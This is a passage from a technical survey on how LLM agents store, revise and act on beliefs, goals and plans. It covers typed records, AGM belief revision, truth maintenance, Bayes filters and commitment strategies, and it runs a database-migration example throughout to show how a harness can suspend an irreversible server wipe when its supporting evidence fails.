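Their remedy is to give every entry a fixed role, such as observed event, attributed report, derived conclusion, recorded belief or hypothesis. An entry that depends on a model's guess or an unverified document can never become an observed event or an attributed report. If the agent draws a conclusion from an entry, the conclusion becomes a separate entry and the original keeps its role.

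He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases of their own. The full scheme allowed all five supported statements and let none of the 19 unsupported ones through without a qualification. A check that used only source tags let 18 of the 19 through. This suggests that the store needs to record what kind of support a source gives, as well as naming the source. But the cases were structured data, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would assign the roles correctly.

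Instructions need a separate role because evidence doesn't determine whether they are binding. The operator's rule is binding because the operator has the authority to set it. If the same sentence appears on a web page, the store should record only that the page contains it. B2 depends on both kinds of entry, so a reviewer has to check both whether the backup succeeded and whether the operator gave that permission.

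### Five formats compared

The same information can take very different forms, and they differ in how much a program can verify without a person's help.

| Format | What a person can check | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | Whether the text makes sense | File size and date |
| Memory blocks | The same, one topic at a time | Length and permission to edit |
| Typed records | Individual values | Whether each required field is present and well formed |
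| Logical belief base | Facts, after learning the notation | Whether a plan's conditions match the facts and their sources |
| Natural-language belief base | Individual sentences | Whether a plan's conditions probably follow, using a second model |

In free text, the whole example might shrink to "Backup OK, can wipe old box". An engineer would understand that, but a program couldn't reliably separate the observation from the permission, or block the wipe if the backup failed.

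Memory blocks add a little structure. *MemGPT* (2023) describes a system in which the model edits its own memory by writing function calls. The software runs a call only if its arguments are valid, but it relies on the model for the accuracy of the edit. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* documents the version in MemGPT's successor, where each block has a label, a description, a character limit and a plain-text value. The model sees every block at every step. A developer can make a block read-only, which would suit the operator's rule because the agent could not change it. If two processes write to the same block at the same time, the later write erases the earlier one, because each write replaces the whole value.

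According to Letta's *MemFS*, Letta has since moved its agents' memory to text files in a git repository, the kind of version history that programmers use for code. Every saved edit stays in the history, so a person can see what changed and when. But each file has only a short header with a name and description, so nothing links B2 to B1 unless the agent mentions the connection in the text.

Typed records go further, as Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, show. They divide a job into stages and give each a schema, a list of the fields its output must have. Each stage works as follows:

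1. The software fetches only the stored results that the stage has declared it needs.
2. The model produces an output from them.
3. The software checks the output against the schema.
4. If it passes, the software saves it to the store.
5. If it fails, the model tries again with the same input plus the error message.

If the retries run out, the software reports the stage, the last output and the error. A person can then correct one small record and resume from there. Each saved result also gets an audit record that includes its inputs, the outcome of the check and the time.

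Asthana and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on two tasks, ten times each. One task was to find out why a payment service had crashed. They removed a required field from one stage's output and counted the tokens used to recover. Their system used 436 tokens on average, compared with 904 for a single prompt and 1,632 for a fixed sequence of stages that had to rerun everything after the failure.

The saving is real but small compared with the extra tokens and time the structure requires. A normal run used 2,716 tokens and took 29 seconds, against 904 tokens and 10 seconds for the single prompt. At those rates, a run would need about four failures before the structured version became more efficient. Without deliberate sabotage, only two of 100 stage executions failed the check on this task. All three versions got every answer right, so the experiment couldn't show a gain in accuracy. It also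 shows little about large inputs. Asthana and colleagues describe an input of 84,000 records, which couldn't fit into 904 tokens, so either the model received a much smaller version or the count left the records out. The stronger argument for the design is that a person can inspect and correct each stage.

However, a schema can't check whether a value is true. It would accept B1 with every field in place even if the backup file were empty.

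A program can check how entries in a logical belief base relate to one another. AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, pairs the belief base with a library of plans (Omicini, *AgentSpeak(L) & Jason*). In Jason, a widely used version of the language, B1 could read "backup(nightly,succeeded)[source(percept)]". The square brackets contain an annotation. According to Jason's documentation, the interpreter automatically adds a source to every belief: "percept" for something sensed, "self" for the agent's own notes, or the name of another agent that supplied it.

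Plans can use these annotations. A programmer could write a wiping plan that applies only if the belief base contains a belief, annotated "source(percept)", that the backup succeeded. If the agent had only noted to itself that the backup succeeded, the condition, which is checked without a language model, would not match and the plan would not run.

The standard source annotation is fairly crude. In an example from Mines Saint-Étienne teaching slides, the belief that Alice is a liar has both "self" and "bob" as sources, which doesn't show whether the agent reached that view independently or simply believed Bob. Programmers can add annotations for supporting beliefs or certainty, but they then have to maintain them. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) offers a broader formal vocabulary that includes justifications and that programs can query.

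NatBDI, the system that Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, built, keeps the BDI machinery but writes beliefs as ordinary sentences. People also write the plans in near-ordinary English. For example, if the task is to get the metal pot, and the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard, then it should open the cupboard and take the pot. A second language model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For a belief base B and a plan with conditions C, the plan applies if

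$$\bigwedge_{c \in C} \; \bigvee_{b \in B} \text{nli}(c, b)$$

For every condition, the model must judge that at least one belief implies it. For example, the belief "This room is called the kitchen" implies the condition "you are in the kitchen", so the condition holds.

In NatBDI, each condition has to follow from a single belief. "The agent may wipe the old server" follows from B1 and the operator's rule together but from neither alone, so NatBDI could use that condition only if B2 were already in the store.

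The reliability of the check also depends on the model that makes it. Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. On nine versions of a task that involved melting something, it scored 0.67 out of 1 with a model of 355 million parameters and 0.23 with a model of 22 million. The two models' accuracy was much closer on a standard test of such sentence judgements, at 90.8% and 82.2%. One wrong judgement can end a plan early, so small differences in accuracy add up over a long task.

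NatBDI stores no history and replaces all its beliefs after every action. This works because ScienceWorld gives a new description of the agent's current situation each time, which real tools rarely do. A database agent that worked the same way would lose B1 as soon as it ran another command.

### What structure leaves out

Suppose the operator writes, "Go easy on the old server until Anna is back, she might still need something from it." The sentence is part permission, part warning and part guess, has no clear end date, and fits none of the fields in the table. If the agent records it as "wipe allowed: no", the entry omits the reason and the condition that would lift the ban, but if the agent leaves the sentence out, P1 goes ahead.

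Bădică and colleagues note that the explicit knowledge bases of earlier decades were easy to audit and edit, but failed on anything outside their rules and were too slow to extend by hand. *Time and Space* warns against having the system decide who "mom" refers to as it saves a message, because the tidier entry makes a wrong guess hard to spot. It recommends keeping the original records unchanged and deriving everything else from them, so that the system can rebuild an entry if its first reading was wrong. A free-text field for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere would also help. Kausik and colleagues found that records usually worked better as prose, which is another reason to keep some ordinary language in the entry.

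A numerical confidence can imply more precision than the evidence supports. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the beliefs marked 0.9 turn out to be true. Asking a model to fill in a confidence field doesn't guarantee calibration. Asthana and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence outputs to a person for review, but an overconfident model would rarely trigger that review.

An inflated score could also prevent a mistake from being corrected. In *Truth for Believable AI*, the system accepts a user's correction only if its confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or its document store supports the correction. If the system had wrongly given B1 a score of 0.95, it would reject an operator's report that the backup was corrupt unless a document supported the report. Until someone has compared the scores with actual outcomes, it is probably safer to base decisions on a belief's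 source and status, which a program can check.

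## How should stored beliefs change when new evidence arrives?

When new evidence contradicts an entry, other entries may have to change too. In the database example, the agent has recorded that the nightly backup succeeded (B1), concluded that it may wipe the old server (B2) and planned the wipe (P1). Suppose a checksum test on the backup then fails, which means the copy differs from the original. If the agent only adds "checksum failed" to the store, B2 and P1 stay in place and the wipe could go ahead without a usable backup.

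There are three main approaches to revising stored beliefs. Logicians have studied which beliefs can be held together consistently after a new one is added. Truth maintenance systems record the reasons for each belief and trace those reasons when a belief fails. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible situation and update it with every observation.

### Adding, removing and revising beliefs

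The standard logical theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in a 1985 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the subject grew out of computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on how a rational person changes their mind.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, and defines three operations:

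- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to avoid a contradiction.

If Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from X, expansion is

$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$$

Revision combines the other two operations. The formula is known as the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

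$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here ÷ means contraction and ¬p means "not p". To accept that the backup is corrupt, the system first gives up the belief that it is sound, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. It then adds the belief that the backup is corrupt.

Contraction is the difficult part because there is often more than one way to do it. Suppose the operator writes that the agent may not wipe the old server. B1 and the operator's earlier rule together imply that it may, so the agent must give up at least one of them. Either the backup failed or the rule has changed, and the agent can't determine which by logic alone.

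AGM leaves this choice to a selection function, which picks the best of the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence. The agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. One way to define "best" is by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent would lose by giving them up. A law of nature, for example, usually ranks above a single observation. But someone has to supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory offers little guidance on how to get it from users, data or experts.

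Whatever the ranking, AGM sets six basic requirements for revision, called postulates.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | The result contains the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together. |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the system removes nothing. |
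| Consistency | The result contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |

Two further postulates together require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is compatible with the beliefs that result from revising by p.

These requirements are too weak to protect unrelated beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that satisfies them all yet discards every old belief whenever the new one contradicts any of them. Under that rule, an agent that learned of the failed checksum would also discard the database's port number. Later versions of the theory add a requirement to leave unrelated beliefs alone, and a practical store needs one too.

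Success is the most disputed postulate, because it gives new information priority over old beliefs however doubtful the source. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates in general by arguing that people who violate them are revising irrationally. For success, that argument is hard to accept when an agent reads web pages, any of which might contain a claim that the operator has approved the wipe. Logicians have developed "non-prioritised" versions of belief revision that can reject new information. In one of these, screened revision, a protected set of core beliefs can't change, and the system rejects any sentence that conflicts with them. Operators could protect their own rules this way. The alternative is to record only that the page contains the claim, as with any instruction found on a web page.

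### Finite stores and infinite sets

AGM's belief sets are infinite because they include every logical consequence of every belief. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and to endless similar statements. A real store is closer to a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs the agent holds in their own right. The agent derives its other beliefs from this list and drops them when the list no longer supports them.

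Two belief bases can imply the same beliefs now but different ones after the same new evidence arrives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party won't support it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

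The database agent could store B2 either way. If it stores B2 as a separate fact, B2 survives the loss of B1, as Abe's belief about Smith survived. If it stores only B1 and the operator's rule, and a program derives the permission from them, the permission disappears with B1. A reviewer who reads only the current contents might not notice the difference, so the store should show which entries are derived.

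Revising a finite list of beliefs can still be hard. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A few dozen simple entries are unlikely to be a problem, but checking a large store for contradictions after every tool call could be slow. Checking only nearby entries is faster but can miss a conflict elsewhere.

### Was the belief wrong, or did the world change?

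The failed checksum has two possible explanations. The file may have been corrupt from the start, in which case B1 was never good evidence of a usable backup. Or the file may have been sound at 02:00 and damaged by a disk fault at 08:00.

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that revision and update need different rules. They use "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for changing a store because the world has changed. Most changes to ordinary databases are updates, such as raising an employee's salary by 5%. In their view, the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they fit updates.

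Aravanis (2021) credits them with the example that made the problem well known. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she then learns that there is a book on the table, she can conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that someone has just put a book there, she can't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. AGM rules out the magazine in both cases, because "there is a book on the table" is compatible with her old beliefs and Vacuity therefore requires her to keep "not both".

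Adding times to the sentences solves this particular problem. "Not both at 10:00" and "a book at 10:05" together imply nothing about whether there was a magazine at 10:05. This is another reason to give each entry two timestamps.

An agent with dated beliefs still has to decide how long each one lasts. If it read at 09:00 that the database port was 6432, it probably has to assume at 09:30 that the port is the same, because it can't recheck everything before each action. The frame problem in artificial intelligence is the general difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update don't fully resolve such questions. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) found that these rules depend on several strong assumptions that may limit their use in artificial intelligence.

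The agent often can't tell at first whether it needs revision or update. Either explanation of the checksum is reason enough to stop the wipe, but the two require different investigations. If the file was corrupt from the start, the tool's other success messages are suspect as well. If a disk fault damaged it later, other files on that disk may be at risk. The store should let the agent record that the backup is unusable without specifying when it became unusable.

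### Storing reasons

Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, is older than AGM and closer to what an agent's harness could run. Almeida and Casals describe truth maintenance systems as recording which beliefs support which, and recalculating each belief's status when its support changes. The idea was already common by 1980, when a bibliography by Doyle and London listed about 250 papers on belief revision and classed 67 of them under logical dependencies.

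In such a system, each derived belief has one or more justifications. A justification is a list of entries that support the belief together. The belief stands as long as at least one of its justifications is intact. When the checksum test fails, the harness can proceed as follows:

1. It stores the failed test as a new observation, B3.
2. It withdraws the tool's success message as grounds for B1 and marks B1 as retracted.
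3. It follows the link from B1 to B2. B2 needed both B1 and the operator's rule, so it marks B2 as unsupported.
4. It finds that B2 was a precondition of P1 and suspends P1.
5. It leaves the operator's rule and the copying of the orders alone, because neither depends on B1.

Only the second step requires judging that a failed checksum outweighs a success message, and a programmer can make that judgement in advance. Doyle's system allowed justifications that hold only while some other belief is absent, so B1's justification could be "the tool reported success, and no checksum test has failed". A program can then carry out the whole sequence without a language model.

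Marking B2 as unsupported is different from marking it as false. The operator may have given separate permission to wipe the server, whatever the state of the backup, in which case B2 would still be justified without B1. The store therefore has to record that B1 and the rule support B2 only together, while the separate permission supports it alone, which a plain list of related entries doesn't do.

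Recorded reasons also prevent a store from restoring too much. One of AGM's postulates for contraction, called Recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore everything lost with it. In a well-known counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery would bring back the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for either is still the novel. In a store with justifications, both beliefs would list the novel as their source and would not return.

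In 1986, Johan de Kleer published a variant that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. B2's label would include the assumptions that the backup tool is reliable and that the operator's rule is still in force. A reviewer could then find out what would follow if the tool were unreliable, without changing the store or rerunning the agent.

These systems depend on the agent recording links correctly. If the agent never recorded that B2 depended on B1, the program would stop at B1 and P1 would go ahead. Beliefs can also end up supporting themselves. For example, an agent might set a dashboard to "migration complete" and later cite the dashboard as evidence that the migration is complete. To catch this, the program has to trace each belief back to a source other than the agent.

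### Overwriting and superseding

The simplest way to store the new evidence is to overwrite B1 with "the nightly backup is corrupt". This leaves one current value but erases the earlier belief that would explain why the agent scheduled a wipe.

The alternative is to close the old entry and link it to its replacement. Temporal knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as dated links between things, work in this way. For B1, the dates depend on what went wrong:

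| | Corrupt from the start | Damaged at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| When the backup was usable | Never | 02:00 to 08:00 |
| When the agent relied on B1 | 09:00 to 09:05 | 09:00 to 09:05 |
| Type of change | Revision | Update |

A single "superseded" label would hide this difference, so the store needs both pairs of dates.

Superseding also makes it easier to undo a mistaken correction. Suppose someone discovers at 09:20 that the checksum test read the wrong file and the backup is fine. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) lists four additional postulates for repeated revision, which Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997. Under one of them, if a later sentence contradicts an earlier one, the agent should end up with the same beliefs as if the earlier sentence had never arrived, so the false alarm should have no lasting effect on what the agent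 believes. A store that closed B1 and B2 at 09:05 can reopen them. If it had deleted them, the agent would have to find and derive them again, and might not end up with the same beliefs.

Thielscher and Son extend the postulates to groups of agents that have beliefs about the world and about one another. If one agent learns of the failed checksum, another may still believe that the backup is sound. A store that several agents share would therefore need to record which of them have received the correction, or make sure they all receive it before any of them acts.

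The main drawback of superseding is that the store keeps growing. If the harness shows the model every closed entry along with the current ones, the model can again use an old value instead of the new one. It makes more sense to give the model only the current entries by default and leave the history for audits and questions about the past.

### The Bayes filter

So far, each belief has been either accepted or not. The Bayes filter instead updates the probabilities in a belief state, in two steps. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the standard formulas. The first step, prediction, allows for what the agent's last action may have changed:

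$$p_{\text{predicted}}(y) = \sum_{x} p_{\text{old}}(x)\, T(x \to y)$$

Here p_old(x) is the probability of situation x before the action, and T(x → y) is the chance that the action turns situation x into situation y. The second step, correction, takes account of the new observation:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{predicted}}(y)\, Z(y)}{\sum_{x} p_{\text{predicted}}(x)\, Z(x)}$$

Z(y) is the probability of that observation if the situation is y. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

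The two steps roughly match Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between changes in the world, which prediction handles, and new information about it, which correction handles. Prediction is easy to leave out by mistake. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted it and therefore gave wrong probabilities whenever an action could change the situation.

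A standard test problem called Tiger shows how the filter works. A tiger is behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other door earns 10. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so of the filter's two steps, prediction and correction, only correction changes the agent's belief.

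After one report of a tiger on the left, the probability of "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.85. After a second report that agrees, it becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

The expected value of opening the right-hand door is 10 times the probability that the tiger is on the left, minus 100 times the probability that it is on the right.

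| Reports so far | Probability of "left" | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

Opening the door is worthwhile only if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above about 0.91. A written belief such as "the tiger is probably on the left" would fit both 0.85, when the agent should keep listening, and 0.97, when it should open the door. The order of the reports does not affect the probability.

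### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder built this filter as a separate program, the Belief-State Engine. After each observation, the engine recalculates the probabilities and passes them to a language model, which chooses the next action without access to the earlier actions and observations. They compared this arrangement with a reactive agent, which receives only the latest observation, and with an agent that keeps its beliefs as free text. All three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

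The second task, a simulated network attack, was larger. Each of six computers was either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible situations. Scans were sometimes wrong.

| Average over 40 episodes | Engine | Text belief | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: successful episodes | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Tiger: times listened | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger: points | 3.06 | −12.00 | −12.00 |
| Network: points | −2.80 | 7.87 | −5.40 |
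| Network: error in beliefs (Brier score) | 0.908 | 0.779 | 0.880 |

(The first row gives totals, and the points give slightly less weight to later steps.)

On Tiger, the reactive and text-belief agents opened a door after a single report, while the agent with the engine usually listened again first. Its 95% success rate is close to the 97% calculated for two agreeing reports, and the others' 80% is not far from the 85% expected after one. Seeing the probability seems to have made the model wait for better evidence.

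This is still weak evidence against text beliefs. The text-belief agent always acted on its first turn, so it never carried a record from one step to the next, and the Tiger test couldn't show whether it would combine several reports correctly. The engine's advantage is also uncertain. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the 95% confidence interval for its score excludes zero, but their table gives an interval from −4.41 to 8.24, which includes zero. A rerun of the same setup for a different comparison succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes, or 84%.

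On the network task, the differences in points were too small to distinguish from chance. The text-belief agent had the highest average, and its beliefs were also closer to the truth by Brier score, although the agents chose their own scans and so worked from different evidence. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the engine improved both points and belief accuracy on both tasks.

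The engine did better than the text-belief agent on a third measure, decision consistency. Two different histories can lead to exactly the same probabilities, as "left, left, right" and "left, right, left" do in Tiger. An agent that acts only on its beliefs should then choose its next action in the same way. To test this, Chattopadhayay and Halder sampled actions after each of two such histories, h and h′, and compared the resulting distributions, π and π′, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

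$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + \pi')$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if the agent chooses in the same way after both histories, and about 0.693 if it never chooses the same action after both. The median was 0 for the engine and 0.043 for the text-belief agent. The middle half of the pairs ranged from 0 to 0.229 for the engine and from 0 to 0.693 for the text-belief agent.

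That comparison covers only 24 pairs, all from the network task, with five samples per history. The reactive agent scored 0 throughout that middle range, so consistency doesn't show that an agent uses its evidence well. The engine also has a built-in advantage, because equal probabilities produce identical input for the model, and any remaining difference comes from randomness in the model's output. Identical input is still useful to a reviewer, who can rule out the wording of old messages as a cause of the agent's behaviour.

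The abstract describes a much larger study than the one Chattopadhayay and Halder ran. It mentions six baselines, ten ablations (tests that change or remove one part of the system) and a replication on an open-weights model that "confirms" the effect. In the body of the paper, they explain that they couldn't afford the model calls for most of this. They count three of the six baselines as completed, but one of those is the engine itself, so only two of the six comparison agents ran. They completed three of the ten ablations and didn't run the open-weights replication.

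One of the missing baselines was ReAct, which keeps the full transcript, so the study can't show whether the engine beats an agent with all the same evidence in its context window. The ablations were also a poor test of the prediction step. Removing it made little difference, but listening never moves the tiger, and no action in the simplified network task changed a computer's state. As expected, removing the correction step left the probability at 0.5 on Tiger, and the agent succeeded in only one of 25 episodes.

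### Where the probabilities come from

The engine could calculate exact probabilities because the rules of both tasks supplied T and Z. In Tiger, for example, the 85% figure is given in the problem statement. An agent working with real tools rarely has such figures.

The probability that a backup is corrupt after a failed checksum test depends heavily on how often the test wrongly fails sound files. Suppose that 2% of backups are corrupt, and that the backup tool reports success for every sound backup and for half of the corrupt ones. After a success message, the probability that the backup is corrupt is about 1%. If the checksum test then fails, and it fails for 99% of corrupt files and one sound file in 1,000, the probability rises to about 91%. If the test instead fails for one sound file in 100, the probability rises to only about 50%. These figures are invented, and an operator would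 probably not know the real ones.

Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model of the environment is wrong. Their engine flags an event for an operator to review if it receives an observation that the model treats as impossible, but it can't detect subtler errors, such as a false-alarm rate that is ten times too low. Even with a correct environment model, their theorem doesn't show that the language model will choose good actions from the probabilities.

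The number of possible situations also limits exact updating. Six computers with two possible states each produce 64 situations, while 30 yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion, and the basic prediction step compares every situation with every other. Approximate methods can help, for example by tracking a sample of likely situations, but their results are not exact and they still need a model of how the environment behaves.

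An exact filter is therefore most useful for small, well-understood parts of a job, such as deciding whether a sensor with a known error rate has failed. For the planned wipe, recorded reasons are enough. The failed checksum removes the support for B2, so the harness can suspend P1 without calculating whether the chance of corruption is 50% or 91%.

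## When should an agent keep, change or drop a goal or a plan?

An agent should revise a belief as soon as good evidence contradicts it, because a belief is useful only if it matches the facts. A plan is a commitment to a course of action. It helps only if the agent sticks to it long enough to finish something, so the agent should usually keep it through small changes in its situation.

Suppose the database agent is copying the shop's orders to the new server and notices halfway through that another export tool might be faster. If it reconsiders its plan whenever this happens, it uses time and tokens comparing tools, and each switch leaves a half-finished copy behind. But an agent that never reconsiders would keep trying to copy after the new server's disk had filled up. The links between entries only partly help the agent decide what to do. When the checksum test failed, the harness could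 use the links to justify suspending the wipe, but they didn't determine whether the agent should then make a new backup, ask the operator or give up on the wipe.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three strategies for an agent that intends to bring about some outcome φ. A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that φ is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved φ or no longer has φ as a goal. In symbols, the agent keeps the intention until the following holds:

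$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Blind:} \quad & \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \\
\text{Single-minded:} \quad & \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\,\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional } \Diamond\varphi) \\
\text{Open-minded:} \quad & \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \neg\,\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional } \Diamond\varphi)
\end{aligned}$$

BEL means that the agent believes something, and GOAL means that it has something as a goal. The diamond means "at some point in the future", and "optional" means that what follows it is true in at least one possible course of events.

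If a fire destroys the new server, a blindly committed agent keeps trying to copy the orders to it, while a single-minded agent stops. If the operator cancels the move instead, the single-minded agent continues, because copying the orders is still possible. Only an open-minded agent stops, provided the cancellation removes the goal from its store.

A year earlier, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* had based its theory on when an agent may drop a goal. An agent with a persistent goal believes that φ is false now and has chosen that φ should be true later. It can't drop the goal until it believes that φ is true or can never be true. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker, "relativised" commitment, which the agent may also drop if a further stated condition holds. This suits delegated work, since the condition can be that the operator no longer wants the move.

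To drop a goal as impossible, Cohen and Levesque's agent has to believe that the outcome is impossible, whereas the single-minded agent only has to stop believing that it is possible. If a faulty edit deletes the entry "the new server is reachable", a single-minded agent could therefore drop the goal without any evidence that it is impossible. A store would be safer if it required such evidence, for example repeated failed connections.

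All these rules depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. This follows because they assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can give one up only when it believes it has succeeded. But it actually succeeds only if that belief is true, and they point out that the proof doesn't require the agent to act on its intentions. So an agent that wrongly records a task as finished will abandon it, however strong its commitment was.

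### Bold and cautious agents

The commitment strategies define when an agent may drop a goal or plan, but not how often it should check whether to do so. Researchers studied this in Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette presented in *Introducing the Tileworld* in 1990. A robot carries tiles across a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear. The grid keeps changing while the robot reasons.

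*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports that these experiments showed commitment can be an effective way to control reasoning.

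Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex version where the robot also had to refuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent interrupted its work to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

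More committed agents tended to score higher. As the world changed faster, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed grew, peaked and then shrank, but the least committed agent never scored higher. The statistical evidence for a difference was strongest at a rate of change of 20, on a scale from 1 to 60, and weak at both ends.

Pollack explains the rise and fall as a trade-off between the time spent considering new options and the good options missed by ignoring them. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the pace increases, each pause to think does more harm. But at very high speeds the agent can finish only a small share of the available tasks, so passing up a good new one also does more harm. She also found that commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point.

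The Tileworld numbers don't apply to language-model agents. A Tileworld robot that reconsiders loses only time, whereas a language model may also change course for no good reason. But the harness calls the model at every step anyway, so a brief check of the plan may add little overhead. The mechanism Pollack tested is probably more useful than the scores. It filters out new options that conflict with the current plan unless they look important enough to trigger a predefined override.

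Instead of fixing one policy at design time, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide at each step whether reconsidering is worthwhile. They adapt a formula from earlier work by Russell and Wefald:

$$\text{value of deliberating} = \hat{U}(a_d) - \hat{U}(a_{\text{def}}) - TC(|d|)$$

Here a_def is the next action in the current plan, a_d is the action the agent would choose after deliberating, Û is the estimated benefit of each, and TC is the time cost of deliberating. The agent deliberates only if the result is positive. Suppose the database agent would need three minutes to compare export tools, with a one-in-five chance of finding one that saves ten minutes. The expected saving is two minutes, which is less than the three spent comparing, so the agent should carry on copying.

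Schut and Wooldridge report that their agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. However, it knew in advance how likely different changes in the environment were, which they admit is a very demanding assumption. As with the Bayes filter, these probabilities are rarely available for real tools, so a fixed list of events that trigger reconsideration is probably more practical.

### Rules for a store

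Nowaczyk assigns the control of plans to three parts of the software. Adoption filters determine when a proposal becomes a plan, execution monitors check whether the situation still supports the plan, and reconsideration policies set how often the agent plans again and which signals make it do so. This suggests rules like the following for a store.

| Change | Who may make it | What must happen first |
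|---|---|---|
| Add, change or drop a main goal | The user, or an alert that the operator has set up | The harness confirms where the request came from |
| Add a subgoal | The agent | The entry names the main goal it serves |
| Adopt a plan | The harness, or the user if the plan is risky | The plan passes checks on its preconditions and limits |
| Replace a method | The agent | The new steps pass the same checks |
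| Mark a step as done | The harness | A test detects the expected effect |

The agent shouldn't turn everything it expects to happen into a goal. Rao and Georgeff give the example of someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but doesn't intend the pain. Similarly, the database agent may expect the shop to go offline for ten minutes during the move. The store should record this as a belief, because if it were a goal, the agent might take the shop offline even after finding a way to avoid the interruption.

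A proposed plan becomes an adopted one when it passes the filter. For routine steps, the harness can check that the preconditions hold and that no step breaks a limit. For an irreversible step, such as the wipe, the filter can include the operator's approval. That approval should apply only to the version of the plan the operator saw. If the agent later adds an irreversible step or changes the order of the backup and the wipe, the harness should ask again. It probably shouldn't ask about every small edit, because people who receive constant requests tend to stop reading them.

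Approval does little unless the harness also checks what the agent does. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies planning modes and permission checks at the point where the software runs each operation. For the database, the harness could refuse any wipe command that doesn't match an approved step. The structured plans from Codex's "update_plan" tool would suit this check.

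Between these checks, the agent should continue with its plan unless one of a few events occurs:

- A belief that the plan depends on loses its support.
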